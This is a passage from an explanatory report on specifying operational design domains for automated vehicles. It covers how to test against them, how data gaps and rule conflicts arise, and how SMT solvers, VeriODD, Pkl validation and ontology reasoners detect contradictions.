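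Testers can then draw situations at random from the model, so that common ones appear often and rare ones seldom. Coverage by bins, by contrast, counts every combination equally. The model also gives a rule for when to stop testing. To measure a failure rate p to within ±d with 95% confidence, testers need about

n = (1.96/d)² × p

test cases. For a failure rate of 1%, measured to within 0.2 percentage points, that is about 9,600. Wiesbrock also considers a system that may miss at most one person in 100 million. Measuring that rate to within half its own size would take about 1.5 billion tests, so random sampling alone is hardly practical for the strictest safety requirements.

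If a dataset already exists, engineers can compare its proportions with the model's, or reweight old test results to match. Where detailed labels are missing, they can merge classes, for instance by treating all shades of green as one colour.

Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on a railway, with weather, signals, road crossings and tracks of three to seven sections. A research project used an early version to prototype tests for an object detector, but the method has yet to be thoroughly tried on an AI system or compared with conventional testing. The results also depend on how well the classes are chosen. Wiesbrock wants modellers to divide them until the failure rate is about the same throughout each class, but admits that this is hardly possible in practice. One reason is that a class can contain hidden subgroups, such as the X-rays without chest drains.

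Someone has to decide which conditions belong to the ODD before their frequencies are meaningful, because the probability of a condition does not determine whether it is permitted. For example, an ODD might permit snow in May, however unlikely, and forbid rush-hour traffic, even though it is common.

### Tracing recordings to statements

Engineers can keep a written specification and still connect it closely to data. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) recommends that training and test sets be traceable to the ODD, and that data for measuring performance contain conditions in the proportions expected in operation. It also recommends recording the data with equipment as close as possible to the finished system's.

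Rabe, in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, proposes a way to make the connection formal. The ODD becomes a set of scenarios, each of which combines the movement of the vehicle, the movements of others around it and the surroundings, such as a motorway with at least 500 lux of light. Logical constraints remove scenarios that make no sense, such as a car crossing a motorway. Every remaining scenario s then has a "support", the set of data points in dataset D that are examples of it:

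support(s) = {d ∈ D : d is an example of s}

The dataset is complete if every scenario has at least one data point in its support, and sufficient if every support contains some minimum number of data points. A third property is whether the data represent the ODD without bias. Engineers can start from a statement and find the data behind it, or start from an image and find the statement that justifies including it in the dataset.

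Rabe's paper is a plan for a doctoral thesis, and tests on public driving datasets are among its next steps. In the proposed workflow, engineers delete data points that the formal ODD does not require, which reduces the resources needed for training. This step needs care because a recording that matches no scenario may be the only sign that the specification has a gap. Kaakai and colleagues want engineers to analyse data outside the domain because some of it may belong inside.

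Tracing also has to continue from the component up to the whole system. Cappi and colleagues found that an ordinary object detector could hardly determine which of two parallel runways the aircraft should land on, so they limited its domain to images with only one runway that the aircraft could be approaching. They want engineers to report such a restriction to the system level and negotiate it there. If it appeared only in the rules for selecting images, the aircraft's ODD would still include airports with parallel runways.

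### What a gap in the data means

Dependencies between attributes are the best reason to fit a domain to recordings. An expert can name the attributes that affect a landing, but will struggle to write down how the right speed depends on weather and visibility together. Recordings contain such relationships even if no one has thought of them. The kernel method recovers them imperfectly, because its kernels stretch only along the axes. Christensen and colleagues tested it on a narrow band with 1,000 anchors. The overlap with the true region was 0.92 when the band ran parallel to an axis and 0.74 when it sloped steeply.

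The harder problem is interpreting gaps in the data, because gaps with different causes look the same. A dataset of take-offs has no recordings at 15,000 ft because no runway is that high. It may have none in heavy snow because the operator forbids take-offs in those conditions, and none during a volcanic ash warning because no warning was issued that year.

A domain fitted to data covers rare conditions least well. Suppose a permitted condition, such as a police traffic stop, occurs on one trip in 10,000. If engineers record 5,000 trips, there is a 61% chance that none of them includes it. Even if one does, the kernel method covers only a small region around an isolated anchor. With a single attribute, an anchor three times as far from its nearest neighbour as usual gets a kernel only 37% as wide as usual. This caution is sensible, but it may prevent the vehicle from operating in situations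 that its designers intended it to handle.

A domain fitted to recordings can also include conditions that it should exclude. If test drivers regularly drove too fast in the rain, fast driving in the rain becomes part of the fitted domain. Christensen and colleagues say that their region reflects where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. Errors in the data have the same effect. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a scaling error that records an aircraft at 20,000 ft as being at 2,000 ft, in the middle of the take-off domain. They call such points "Inlier" data and warn that they are difficult to tell apart from correct ones. The kernel method would treat this point as another anchor, and Christensen and colleagues have not tested how robust the method is to wrongly labelled points.

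They therefore recommend using the fitted region alongside limits written by experts. The two will sometimes disagree, and the recordings alone cannot show whether the written limit is wrong or the vehicle was somewhere it should not have been.

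## How contradictions arise

A written limit can disagree with recordings or with another written limit. *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle that may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather and up to 40 km/h in rain. Each limit has its own condition, so only one applies at a time. But suppose an author shortens the example to "The vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h. It may not exceed 40 km/h in rain." At 55 km/h in the rain, the vehicle is inside its ODD according to the first sentence and outside it according to the second.

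Most people would read the sentence about rain as an exception and hardly notice a problem. A program that evaluates each statement separately gets two conflicting answers, so someone has to decide in advance which one takes precedence.

### Conflicting, empty and unintended specifications

Let P be the set of situations that at least one statement permits, and F the set that at least one statement forbids. The specification conflicts with itself if these sets overlap:

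P ∩ F ≠ ∅

In the example, the overlap is driving in rain at speeds above 40 km/h and up to 70 km/h. The specification gives a single answer everywhere else, so engineers could use it through a dry summer without noticing the contradiction.

A specification can also be empty, which means that it admits no situation at all. This can happen when every statement is a restriction and all of them must hold, as in Shakeri's model. If Cᵢ is the set of situations that satisfy statement i, the specification is empty when

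C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ = ∅

People soon notice an empty specification because the vehicle never starts. A contradiction that removes only part of the domain is harder to notice. For example, "at most 40 km/h in heavy fog" and "at least 60 km/h on motorways" leave no permitted speed on a motorway in heavy fog, although the vehicle can still drive elsewhere. The specification's author may have intended this exclusion, or may not have realised that the two limits create it.

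A consistent specification can still describe a domain that its authors did not intend, as when someone types 20 mm of rain instead of 2. This is not strictly a contradiction, but many of the same mistakes cause both. It is also the hardest fault to find, because a program can compare statements with each other but not with what their authors meant.

### Rules and exceptions

ASAM's OpenODD concept paper encodes a single sentence in two notations. The sentence allows a vehicle to drive at 0 to 80 km/h, but only at up to 40 km/h in heavy fog. One notation comes from OpenSCENARIO 2.0, a language for describing test scenarios. It lists restrictions that must all hold:

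- speed < 80
- heavy fog ⇒ speed ≤ 40

The other notation resembles a database query and marks situations as suitable or unsuitable. It defines low speed as up to 40 km/h and high speed as more than 40 and up to 80 km/h. High speed is unsuitable in heavy fog. The last line reads "SUITABLE speed_safe AND speed_low EXCEPT WHEN heavy_fog".

At 30 km/h in heavy fog, the vehicle satisfies both restrictions in the OpenSCENARIO version, so it is inside its ODD. In the query version, the exception in the last line stops low speeds in heavy fog from counting as suitable, although the original sentence allows them. That line also uses "speed_safe", which the fragment does not define. The concept paper defines "safe_speed" elsewhere, and a person might take the two for the same term, but a computer would not.

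The versions also differ at exactly 80 km/h, which the OpenSCENARIO version excludes and the query version counts as high speed. An earlier example in the paper, which uses the OpenSCENARIO notation for the same limits, includes 80 km/h.

The query fragment does not specify whether situations it leaves out are inside or outside the ODD, and the result depends heavily on this. The table is based on the assumptions that "speed_safe" is true at every speed shown and that an exception removes a permission without imposing a ban.

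| Situation | Original sentence | OpenSCENARIO version | Query version, restrictive default | Query version, permissive default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h, heavy fog | Inside | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| 60 km/h, clear | Inside | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| 80 km/h, clear | Inside | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| 100 km/h, heavy fog | Outside | Outside | Outside | Inside |

With a restrictive default, the query version allows only low speeds outside heavy fog. With a permissive default, it allows 100 km/h in heavy fog because its only ban ends at 80 km/h. Two lines could express the original sentence under a restrictive default: low speed is suitable, and high speed is suitable except in heavy fog.

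A contradiction arises if a manufacturer treats both versions as the same specification, for instance by using one to select tests and the other in the vehicle's monitor. Neither version contradicts itself. The query version becomes consistent once someone defines the missing term, but it still does not describe what its authors meant.

These errors are not evidence about the OpenODD standard of April 2025. According to ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights*, the concept paper dates from November 2021 and was intended to collect competing proposals for a later project to choose from.

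The word "except" can also cause contradictions because it is ambiguous. Another example in the paper makes speeds above 10 km/h suitable except in heavy rain, then makes heavy rain suitable at speeds between 10 and 60 km/h. These lines conflict at 30 km/h in heavy rain if an exception is a ban, but they are consistent if it only withdraws a permission. But the paper also uses "SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain" to mean that motorways are suitable only without rain. Under a permissive default, withdrawing the permission would leave rainy motorways inside the ODD, contrary to that meaning. The language therefore has to define "except", or authors who interpret it differently will specify different domains.

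A T-junction example contains a more direct conflict. One notation requires traffic to drive on the left, while the other marks left-hand traffic as unsuitable. Combining the two as restrictions would produce a specification that no conditions could satisfy.

### Defaults inside a specification

ISO allows inclusion, exclusion and conditional statements, and requires authors to define relationships between attributes in a prescribed format. Some inclusions also cover things the author has not mentioned. If an author includes a zone, such as a harbour district, everything inside it is part of the ODD unless the author explicitly excludes it.

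This rule can conflict with a restrictive default. Suppose the specification for a harbour shuttle includes the harbour district and lists T-junctions as the only permitted junctions. The port authority then builds a roundabout in the district. The roundabout is inside the ODD under the zone rule but outside it under the restrictive default. A review when the specification was written could not have found an actual case of this conflict, because the roundabout did not exist yet. Connected Places Catapult recommends that a specification with a boundary on a map also define which changes to the road network it allows, so that any other change would take the vehicle outside its ODD.

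A language that gives every statement a precise meaning can prevent some of these conflicts. *A Two-Level Abstraction ODD Definition Language* (Schwalb, Irvine and colleagues, 2021) presents one in which a specification determines whether any given situation is inside or outside the ODD. The language allows both permissive and restrictive constraints, and both people and computers can read it. It also lets a component's supplier control how the component is used by the company that builds it into a vehicle. A companion paper by Irvine and colleagues describes a structured form of natural language, but someone may still change the meaning of a sentence when translating it into formal statements, as the fog example illustrates.

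### Merging two domains

Engineers often build a specification from existing ones. ASAM's example merges a highway ODD (sunny weather, speeds up to 130 km/h) with an urban ODD (sunny or rainy weather, speeds up to 50 km/h).

The obvious method is to join the lists of values for each attribute. Road type becomes highway or urban, weather becomes sunny or rainy, and speed becomes 0 to 130 km/h. The result admits a rainy highway at 130 km/h, which neither original allowed, and an urban road at 130 km/h.

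The reason is that joining values attribute by attribute loses the connections between them. If one ODD allows road types A₁ with weather B₁, and the other allows A₂ with B₂, then

(A₁ × B₁) ∪ (A₂ × B₂) ⊆ (A₁ ∪ A₂) × (B₁ ∪ B₂)

The left side contains only combinations that at least one of the original ODDs allowed, while the right side also contains mixtures, such as a highway from one ODD with rain from the other.

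The mixtures can make up much of the merged specification. The two originals cover a sunny highway with a speed range of 130 km/h, and sunny and rainy urban roads with a range of 50 km/h each, for a total of 230. The merged specification covers four combinations of road and weather with a range of 130 km/h each, for a total of 520. By this count, 56% of the merged domain comes from neither original. The share grows quickly with more attributes. If two specifications each fix ten attributes and differ on all of them, the originals cover two combinations and the merged specification covers 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

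ASAM avoids the error by specifying the values separately for each road type. Its combined ODD gives one speed range for highways and another for urban roads, and permits rain only on urban roads. A search for conflicting statements would not find the error, because the faulty version would be consistent.

The word "combine" is also ambiguous. If engineers require every situation to satisfy both original specifications, the road has to be a highway and an urban road at once, so the merged specification is empty. But sometimes this is the right operation, as in another ASAM example that combines three weather limits: no storm, at most light rain, and no snow. The example has three levels of wind and four of rain. If snow is either present or absent, there are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations, and requiring all three limits leaves 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 of them.

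A comment in the code suggests that a union would also work because the limits do not overlap. The limits restrict different attributes, but the sets of situations they permit do overlap. A union of those sets would admit any situation that satisfies at least one limit, which is 22 of the 24 combinations, including a storm with heavy rain but no snow. The comment may refer instead to a union of the lists of restrictions, which has the opposite effect because each added restriction can only make the domain smaller.

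Reusing part of an ODD can also create a contradiction. ASAM asks for a new ODD with "the weather part of ODD1 and the whole of ODD2", but the whole of ODD2 includes its weather. In the OpenSCENARIO version, one line sets everything equal to ODD2, and the next sets the weather equal to that of ODD1. If both restrictions apply, and ODD1 allows only sun while ODD2 allows only rain, the new ODD is empty. The intent was presumably for ODD1's weather to replace ODD2's.

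Connections between attributes can also disappear within a single specification. Connected Places Catapult gives the example of a vehicle that cannot turn right at roundabouts. To find suitable test scenarios, an engineer might search a database for

NOT (right turn AND roundabout)

This search rejects a scenario in which the vehicle turns right at a T-junction and later turns left at a roundabout. The scenario is inside the intended ODD, but the database records only that it contains a right turn and a roundabout. Engineers could therefore miss an important test even though the search condition appears to match the limit. Connected Places Catapult suggests dividing scenarios into simple scenes with at most one junction each, so that the data link each manoeuvre to its junction.

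### A city's requirements and a vehicle's ODD

Two documents can differ without contradicting each other. In one of ASAM's examples, a city describes the conditions that automated vehicles must handle on its streets, and a manufacturer describes what its vehicle can handle.

| Attribute | City's requirements | Vehicle's ODD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to 60 km/h | Up to 50 km/h | None if the vehicle can cope with other traffic at 60 km/h |
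| Traffic density | Low, medium or high | Low or medium | High density |
| Other road users | No lorries | No cyclists | Cyclists |
| Weather | Sun, fog, rain or snow | Sun or rain | Fog and snow |
| Roads | Urban roads, ramps, highway entries and exits | Urban roads | Ramps and highway entries and exits, under a restrictive default |

ASAM concludes that the vehicle may not drive itself in this city. It does not mention the difference in roads, and its diagram of the comparison leaves out the ramps and the highway entries and exits.

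The city's document and the manufacturer's can both be accurate. Cyclists do ride in the city, and the vehicle cannot handle them. This is a capability gap, because the vehicle's ODD (V) does not cover everything in the city's requirements (R):

R ⊄ V

If we leave speed and roads aside, the city requires 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations of traffic density, weather and the presence or absence of cyclists. The vehicle covers 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 of them, which leaves a gap of 20.

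A contradiction arises if someone also claims that the vehicle's ODD covers the city, for instance in a contract between the council and the manufacturer. The contract would then require R ⊆ V, while its appendices show that R is not a subset of V. Deleting "no cyclists" from the vehicle's specification would make the documents agree on that point, but the vehicle still could not handle cyclists.

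The speeds only appear to conflict. ASAM explains that 50 km/h is the vehicle's top speed, while 60 km/h is the speed of the surrounding traffic, and a slow vehicle can still cope with faster traffic. However, the diagrams put both numbers under "traffic", so a reader could take 50 km/h as the fastest traffic the vehicle can handle, which would leave a real gap. ASAM adds that some countries allow only vehicles with a top speed of at least 60 km/h on highways, so the vehicle's own limit would exclude it there.

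Calling both documents ODDs, as ASAM does, makes these mistakes more likely. If an engineer merged the two documents by keeping only the conditions they share, the resulting ODD would be consistent, but it would describe a city without cyclists, fog, snow or dense traffic. It would therefore be useless for deciding whether the vehicle can drive in the real city.

### Different teams

Manufacturers and their suppliers develop automated vehicles together, so several organisations may write or interpret the same ODD. For *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 people for about an hour each to study how practitioners define ODDs: seven from companies that supply carmakers directly, four from carmakers in Sweden, China and Japan, one from a Japanese research company and one from the Swedish Transport Administration. The researchers grouped the answers into themes,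 presented these to a focus group of four interviewees, and reported those that a majority of the group supported.

All 13 interviewees agreed with SAE's definition, but all said that the ODD lacks a standard format. Most also thought the definition incomplete because it leaves out the state of the vehicle, such as what its sensors can do. Teams that disagree about this scope can reach opposite conclusions about whether a vehicle is within its ODD. If a car is on a sunny motorway and its only problem is a muddy camera, a team that counts sensor state as part of the ODD will say the car is outside it, while a team that counts only external conditions will say the car is inside. An annex to ISO 34503, published after the interviews, covers conditions inside the vehicle under a separate name, "operational design conditions".

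The interviewees also described different ways of working. One started with use cases, which are short descriptions of what the system should do, then explored the conditions in which these occur and derived the ODD from those conditions. Another started with a provisional ODD, chose use cases that fit it, and adjusted both until the two were consistent.

Suppose a product team in Stockholm starts with the use case "drives commuters home from work", while a sensor team starts with an ODD limited to daylight. In December the sun sets there before 3 p.m., so most commuters travel home outside the ODD. The teams would find the problem if they went back and forth between the use case and the ODD, as the second interviewee described. But participants reported that such feedback is often missing, and that people who write requirements often have no direct contact with those who implement them.

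Vague wording and undocumented assumptions make such disagreements harder to find. Interviewees said, for example, that the meaning of "good weather conditions" is unclear. If the sensor team thinks the phrase excludes all rain and the planning team thinks it allows drizzle, both can approve the same sentence. They will discover the contradiction only when they replace the phrase with measurable limits. Interviewees also said that developers often receive assumptions about the operating conditions that aren't marked as assumptions.

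Heyn and colleagues did not count contradictions or examine specifications, so their study cannot show how common contradictions are. Most interviews took place at one supplier, and the focus group consisted of people who had already taken part. The study still gives reasons to expect contradictions where several teams share an ODD. Heyn and colleagues also report that the confusion has another effect, which is that developers who do not know the right operating conditions start with an overly cautious ODD. Such an ODD is consistent but narrower than necessary.

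ISO 34503, published in 2023, did not settle working practices at once. *From an idea to an implemented standard*, a 2025 talk for the ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle Technology Conference, described the ODD in its abstract as "still a new concept without real best practice". The speakers were presenting their own work on a standard format and software for it, so this is weaker evidence than the interviews. Companies have since begun to adopt common formats. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Andreas Richter, who manages ODD engineering at Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles, has described the use of OpenODD at MOIA America, a Volkswagen group company.

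### Different levels and versions

Two teams can use the same format and still read its values differently. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns ISO's taxonomy into a template in Pkl, Apple's language for writing configuration files. Its example gives a speed limit of 15.0 and a lane width of 2.8, without units. A team following ASAM's concept paper, which treats numbers without units as being in SI units, would read the speed limit as 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h. Another team might read it as 15 km/h. The lane width is presumably in metres, but a single number does not show whether it is a minimum, a maximum or the only permitted width.

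Templates also supply default values. The lane width in this one is 2.7 unless whoever writes the ODD changes it, so a value that the template's author chose for convenience can become a limit of the finished ODD. Skoglund and colleagues recommend setting values explicitly where they matter for safety. They gave the direction of travel no default, so the ODD's writer has to choose left or right.

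Differences in detail can also cause conflicts, because a document that includes a broad attribute includes everything under it. If a council's document includes "rainfall" and the manufacturer's permits only rain below 2.5 mm per hour, the first covers rain of 5 mm per hour and the second excludes it. This difference is a capability gap when one document describes the city and the other describes the vehicle, but it becomes a contradiction if both are copied into one specification.

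The same distinction applies to the separate ODDs that Kaakai and colleagues derive for the layers of an aircraft system. A camera may have a narrower ODD than the aircraft, which is a contradiction only if the aircraft's safety case relies on the camera in conditions its ODD excludes.

Contradictions can also arise when groups overlap. Connected Places Catapult notes that a dog could be classed as a small, medium-sized or domestic animal. If an author permits domestic animals and excludes medium-sized ones, a medium-sized dog is both permitted and excluded. A strict hierarchy, in which each item belongs to only one group, prevents this but makes some useful limits harder to express.

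Finally, a new version of a taxonomy can break existing specifications or change their meaning, even if it adds no items. If it deletes a category, any specification that mentions the category contains a broken reference, which software can detect. A changed definition is harder to catch. Suppose a manufacturer permits "heavy rain" when the taxonomy defines it as 7.6 to 20 mm per hour, and a later version raises the upper limit to 50. The specification now permits rain of 40 mm per hour, even though nobody designed the vehicle for it. Connected Places Catapult calls such a specification "valid (but wrong)" and recommends a migration tool that shows users how the meaning has changed.

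## Finding contradictions with logic solvers

Software can find a reference to a deleted category with a simple lookup, but to find a conflict between two limits, it must determine whether any situation falls under both. Twenty attributes with four values each give about 1.1 trillion combinations. Logic solvers can find such a conflict, or show that there is none, without checking the combinations one by one.

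### What a solver does

A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a logical formula whose variables are true or false, and determines whether any choice of values makes the formula true. Setting rain to true and fog to false satisfies "(fog or rain) and not fog", but no choice of values satisfies "fog and not fog". No known algorithm is fast on every formula, but solvers handle many large ones quickly because they can rule out many combinations of values at once.

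ODD specifications also contain numbers and words, so engineers use an extension called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues introduce it with a puzzle in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2025). In 10 years Alice will be twice as old as Bob is now, and in 22 years Bob will be twice as old as Alice is now. The user enters these two statements as equations, and the solver returns "sat" (satisfiable) with a solution in which Alice is 18 and Bob is 14. If no solution exists, it returns "unsat".

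The solver works with the formulas themselves, as in school algebra. From "speed ≤ 40" and "speed ≥ 60" it derives 60 ≤ 40, which is false, so it rules out every speed in one step. "Unsat" is therefore a proof that covers every situation the formulas can describe, including infinitely many speeds, whereas simulations can test only finitely many.

Barrett and colleagues show how to ask a solver two kinds of question. To check whether Y is possible under the assumptions X, the user asserts both and looks for the result "sat". To check whether Y follows from X, the user asserts X and the negation of Y. If the result is "unsat", Y must be true whenever X is true.

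### From a readable file to formulas

In *VeriODD* (2025), Rafie, Schindler and Rausch present a tool that applies this to ODDs. Engineers write the specification in YAML, the indented text format that ASAM's OpenODD also uses. VeriODD parses the file into a tree of conditions, translates the tree into SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers, and runs the solver Z3 on the result. It can also produce a version in ordinary logical notation for people to review. Previously, engineers had to do the translation by hand.

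The example is a parking assistant whose specification has three modules:

- supported = (length > 12 m) ∧ (on a curve)
- unsupported = (puddle ∨ snow-covered) ∧ (on the shoulder ∨ partly in the car's lane)
- top level = supported ∧ ¬unsupported

Suppose the car finds a 13 m long, snow-covered space on the shoulder of a curve. The space is long enough and on a curve, so the supported module is true. Its surface and location are both listed in the unsupported module, so that module is true as well. "Not unsupported" is then false, which makes the top-level rule false. Z3 therefore returns "unsat", meaning that the car is not allowed to park there.

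The same formulas give these results for other spaces on a curve:

| Length | Surface | Location | Supported | Unsupported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 m | Snow-covered | Shoulder | True | True | Rejected |
| 13 m | Snow-covered | Car park | True | False | Accepted |
| 13 m | Dry | Shoulder | True | False | Accepted |
| 10 m | Dry | Car park | False | False | Rejected |

The snow-covered space in the car park is acceptable because the unsupported module requires both a bad surface and a bad location. To exclude snow everywhere, and shoulders in all weather, an author would have to join the two conditions with "or" instead of "and". A solver would find no contradiction in either version.

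### Two checks

VeriODD uses the formulas for two checks. The consistency check asserts only the top-level rule and tests whether any situation satisfies it. The situation check adds the current attribute values and tests whether the current situation satisfies the rule. In the parking example, the consistency check gives "sat", since a dry 13 m space on a curve is acceptable, and the situation check gives "unsat" for the snowy shoulder. An "unsat" in the consistency check would be far more serious, because the car could never park anywhere.

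The situation check needs care when a value is missing. Rafie and colleagues' example supplies all four attributes, but a real car may be unable to detect whether a space is on the shoulder. If the formulas omit the location, a solver can assign any location that satisfies them. For a snow-covered space it could assign the car park and return "sat", and the car would then treat the space as permitted even though its location is unknown.

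Barrett and colleagues' second kind of question avoids this problem. The monitor asserts the known values together with the negation of the top-level rule. Only a result of "unsat" shows that the space is inside the ODD regardless of its location. For the snow-covered space, the solver returns "sat" because the space might be on the shoulder, so the car has to get more information or drive on.

### The evaluation of VeriODD

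Rafie and colleagues wrote 145 unit tests, which compare the output of VeriODD's translators with the expected text. They also ran the tool on confidential material from a carmaker and report that it worked as intended.

The unit tests can detect when the translator stops producing the expected text, but not when the expected text was wrong from the start. For example, the SMT-LIB version of the parking example declares the length as a whole number, so the formulas cannot exactly represent a 12.5 m space, which satisfies "> 12 m" in the YAML file. A test that expects this declaration will still pass.

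Rafie and colleagues timed checks of between 10 and 5,000 situations against two specifications, the small parking example and one with 1,000 variables. They describe the parking example as having six variables, but it declares four and contains six conditions. The total time, including translation, grew about linearly with the number of situations.

This is expected because the tool restarted the solver for each situation, so twice as many situations meant twice as many runs. The result suggests that engineers could check a large set of recorded situations this way. It provides little evidence of how the time grows with the complexity of the specification, which matters more when the solver has to search for a situation instead of receiving one. The evaluation also did not measure how many contradictions the tool finds in real specifications.

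### Contradictions that pass the consistency check

A specification can contradict itself about heavy fog and still pass the consistency check, because the solver only has to find one permitted situation, such as a clear day. Rafie and colleagues do not discuss this, and the following analysis of their example is not theirs.

The remedy is to ask for a situation that is both supported and unsupported:

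supported ∧ unsupported

This overlap query searches for a member of P ∩ F, the situations that one statement permits and another forbids. In the parking example, the snow-covered space on the shoulder is one such situation. The top-level rule resolves the conflict in favour of exclusion without reporting it. The author probably wanted that result here, but the rule would hide a mistake in the same way. People should decide whether exclusion takes precedence, and they can only do so if they know about the conflict.

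VeriODD can already run this query if the user selects the supported and unsupported modules together and leaves out the present situation. "Sat" is then a warning, whereas in the ordinary consistency check it is the desired result. To get a complete list, the user excludes the combination of surface and location just returned and repeats the query. After four answers (two surfaces times two locations), the solver returns "unsat", and someone can approve or correct the four exceptions.

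The query works only while permissions and bans are separate. Once a translator has merged them into the single formula "supported and not unsupported", no situation can be both permitted and banned.

It also cannot find a conflict between two restrictions, such as a maximum speed in fog and a higher minimum speed on motorways, because neither permits anything. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, deal with a similar problem in rules for robots. In one example, a care robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes if a dressed patient asks, but another rule forbids opening them within 40 minutes of any request. The robot can obey both rules as long as nobody asks. Their tool therefore assumes that a rule has been triggered and checks whether the robot can still obey all the rules.

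Testing one trigger at a time would miss the conflict in fog, since fog is fine on a country road and a motorway is fine on a clear day. The engineer has to assert both triggers together:

specification ∧ motorway ∧ heavy fog

This gives "unsat" and reveals the gap. A hundred conditional limits have 4,950 pairs of triggers, a manageable number of queries, though some conflicts arise only when three triggers occur together. Not every "unsat" is an error. *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (2024), which is about checking specifications of traffic behaviour, points out that specification writers may intend some triggers never to occur together.

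Feng and colleagues give some idea of how often written rules have such faults. In nine case studies, teams that included lawyers, ethicists and engineers used the researchers' tool on 233 rules, none of which described an ODD. They found 62 issues, about one for every four rules, including conflicts, redundant rules, and rules that were too strict or too weak.

### Overlaps in practice

A published ODD for automated parking contains an overlap of this kind. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses decision trees to learn the limits of the domain from simulations and lists them as seven rules. For certain values of lighting, fog and sun angle, one rule excludes every speed above 43.79 km/h, but the next includes speeds above 56.64 km/h if the rain value is at most 1.84. With those values, a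 car travelling at 60 km/h in dry weather is both outside and inside its ODD.

The consistency check would miss this conflict if it searched only for a situation that some rule includes, but the overlap query would find it immediately. The cause is probably a copying error, since a decision tree gives each situation exactly one answer. The rule that excludes higher speeds should probably have had its boundary at 56.64 km/h.

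Searching for overlaps is older than ODD software. In *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw describe a method developed at the US Naval Research Laboratory that automatically detects missing cases and nondeterminism, where a specification allows more than one result. In *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law*, Lim, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) apply an SMT solver to invented traffic laws. One law limits cars to 90 km/h on workdays, and another sets a limit of 130 km/h on highways. When they used the solver to check that a car never has two different limits at once, it returned the counterexample of a car on a highway on a workday.

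Lim and colleagues also show that exceptions can conflict with each other. They added a rule for sports cars that gave way to the workday rule. The workday rule gave way to the highway rule, which gave way to the sports car rule. Their software detected the cycle when it tried to put the rules in order.

When a solver returns "unsat" for a long specification, engineers still have to find the statements responsible. Suppose a specification has these four:

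1. The road is a motorway.
2. The speed on motorways is at least 60 km/h.
3. The speed is at most 50 km/h.
4. Rainfall is at most 5 mm per hour.

Statements 1, 2 and 3 cannot all hold, but any two of them can, which makes them a minimal inconsistent subset. Comparing statements in pairs would therefore miss the conflict. *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems (Preliminary Version)* (2015) defines consistency checking as finding all such subsets, because a yes-or-no check does not show which statements conflict.

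### Validation in Pkl

The configuration language Pkl offers a simpler check. In the template that Skoglund and colleagues wrote, each attribute has a type and often a range. For example, the speed limit must be between 0 and 30, and the lane width between 2.7 and 3.2. When they entered a speed limit of 31, Pkl rejected the file and printed the violated rule, the value and the line number.

This is easier to understand than a bare "unsat", and it catches some mistakes that a solver might not. VeriODD's translation declares the surface as free text, so the solver treats "snow-covered" and "snow_covered" as different surfaces. Unless the tool rejects the unfamiliar spelling first, a parking space on the shoulder with a misspelled surface no longer satisfies the unsupported module, and the car may park there. Skoglund and colleagues' template restricts the direction of travel to two permitted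 spellings, and a list of permitted surfaces could work the same way.

But this kind of validation tests only the values someone has entered and does not search for situations where two valid limits conflict. If a template required a lane width of at least 3.5 and at most 3.2, validation would reject every width an engineer tried without reporting that no width could pass. Conditional rules can extend the checks to several attributes, but somebody has to think of each rule. It therefore makes sense to validate the individual values first and then give the file to a solver.

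### Reasoning over ontologies

An ontology reasoner works with classes and the relations between them. An author could express the earlier conflict over medium-sized dogs in four statements:

- Every domestic animal is permitted.
- Every medium-sized animal is excluded.
- Nothing is both permitted and excluded.
- Every medium-sized dog is a domestic animal and a medium-sized animal.

The reasoner infers that the class "medium-sized dog" can have no members, which reveals the conflict. *OntoGSN* (2025) describes this kind of check for an ontology of safety arguments, in which a reasoner confirmed that the classes could have members and that no contradictions followed from the data.

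This goes further than VeriODD's consistency check because it tests each named class as well as the whole specification. But if nobody has defined a class of medium-sized dogs and no particular dog is in the data, the reasoner flags nothing and only infers that no domestic animal is medium-sized.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use an ontology to represent their parking ODD, partly to allow automated consistency checks. Their ontology specifies, for instance, that the relation "has attribute" links an ODD class, such as rain, to an attribute, such as heavy rain. If someone enters fog, which is a class, as an attribute of rain, a reasoner infers that fog is also an attribute instead of reporting an error. This would be a contradiction only if the ontology also stated that nothing can be both a class and an attribute, and the published statements don't include that rule.

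Numerical limits are another weakness. In their example, "≥ 0.77" is a named item linked to heavy rain. A reasoner that treats this limit as a name cannot calculate that it is incompatible with "< 0.25". An SMT solver can do this calculation easily, but someone has to encode facts such as that a dog is an animal.

Engineers can give the solver the taxonomy as additional formulas. *Denotational Semantics for ODRL* (2026) does this for ODRL, a language for permissions to use digital content. It tests pairs of constraints against taxonomies and other background knowledge, such as which places contain which others. Z3 and a second solver with a different method gave the same answer in all 154 test cases. This agreement is good evidence that the solvers handled the formulas correctly, though a mistake in the background knowledge would affect both.

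### What consistency does not prove

If the overlap query returns "unsat", no situation that the formulas can describe is both supported and unsupported. The limits themselves may still be wrong, as with the mistyped 20 mm of rain.

In the rules that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance learned, the treatment of fog is a more likely sign of error than any contradiction. At speeds above 56.64 km/h and with a rain value above 1.84, the rules include fog values up to 2,615 in the operational design domain and exclude higher ones. Their table defines the fog value as visibility in metres. If the rules use the same unit, they allow the car to drive fast through heavy rain when visibility is poor, but not when it is good. The two rules do not overlap, so a solver would find no contradiction, but an engineer would probably suspect the training data.

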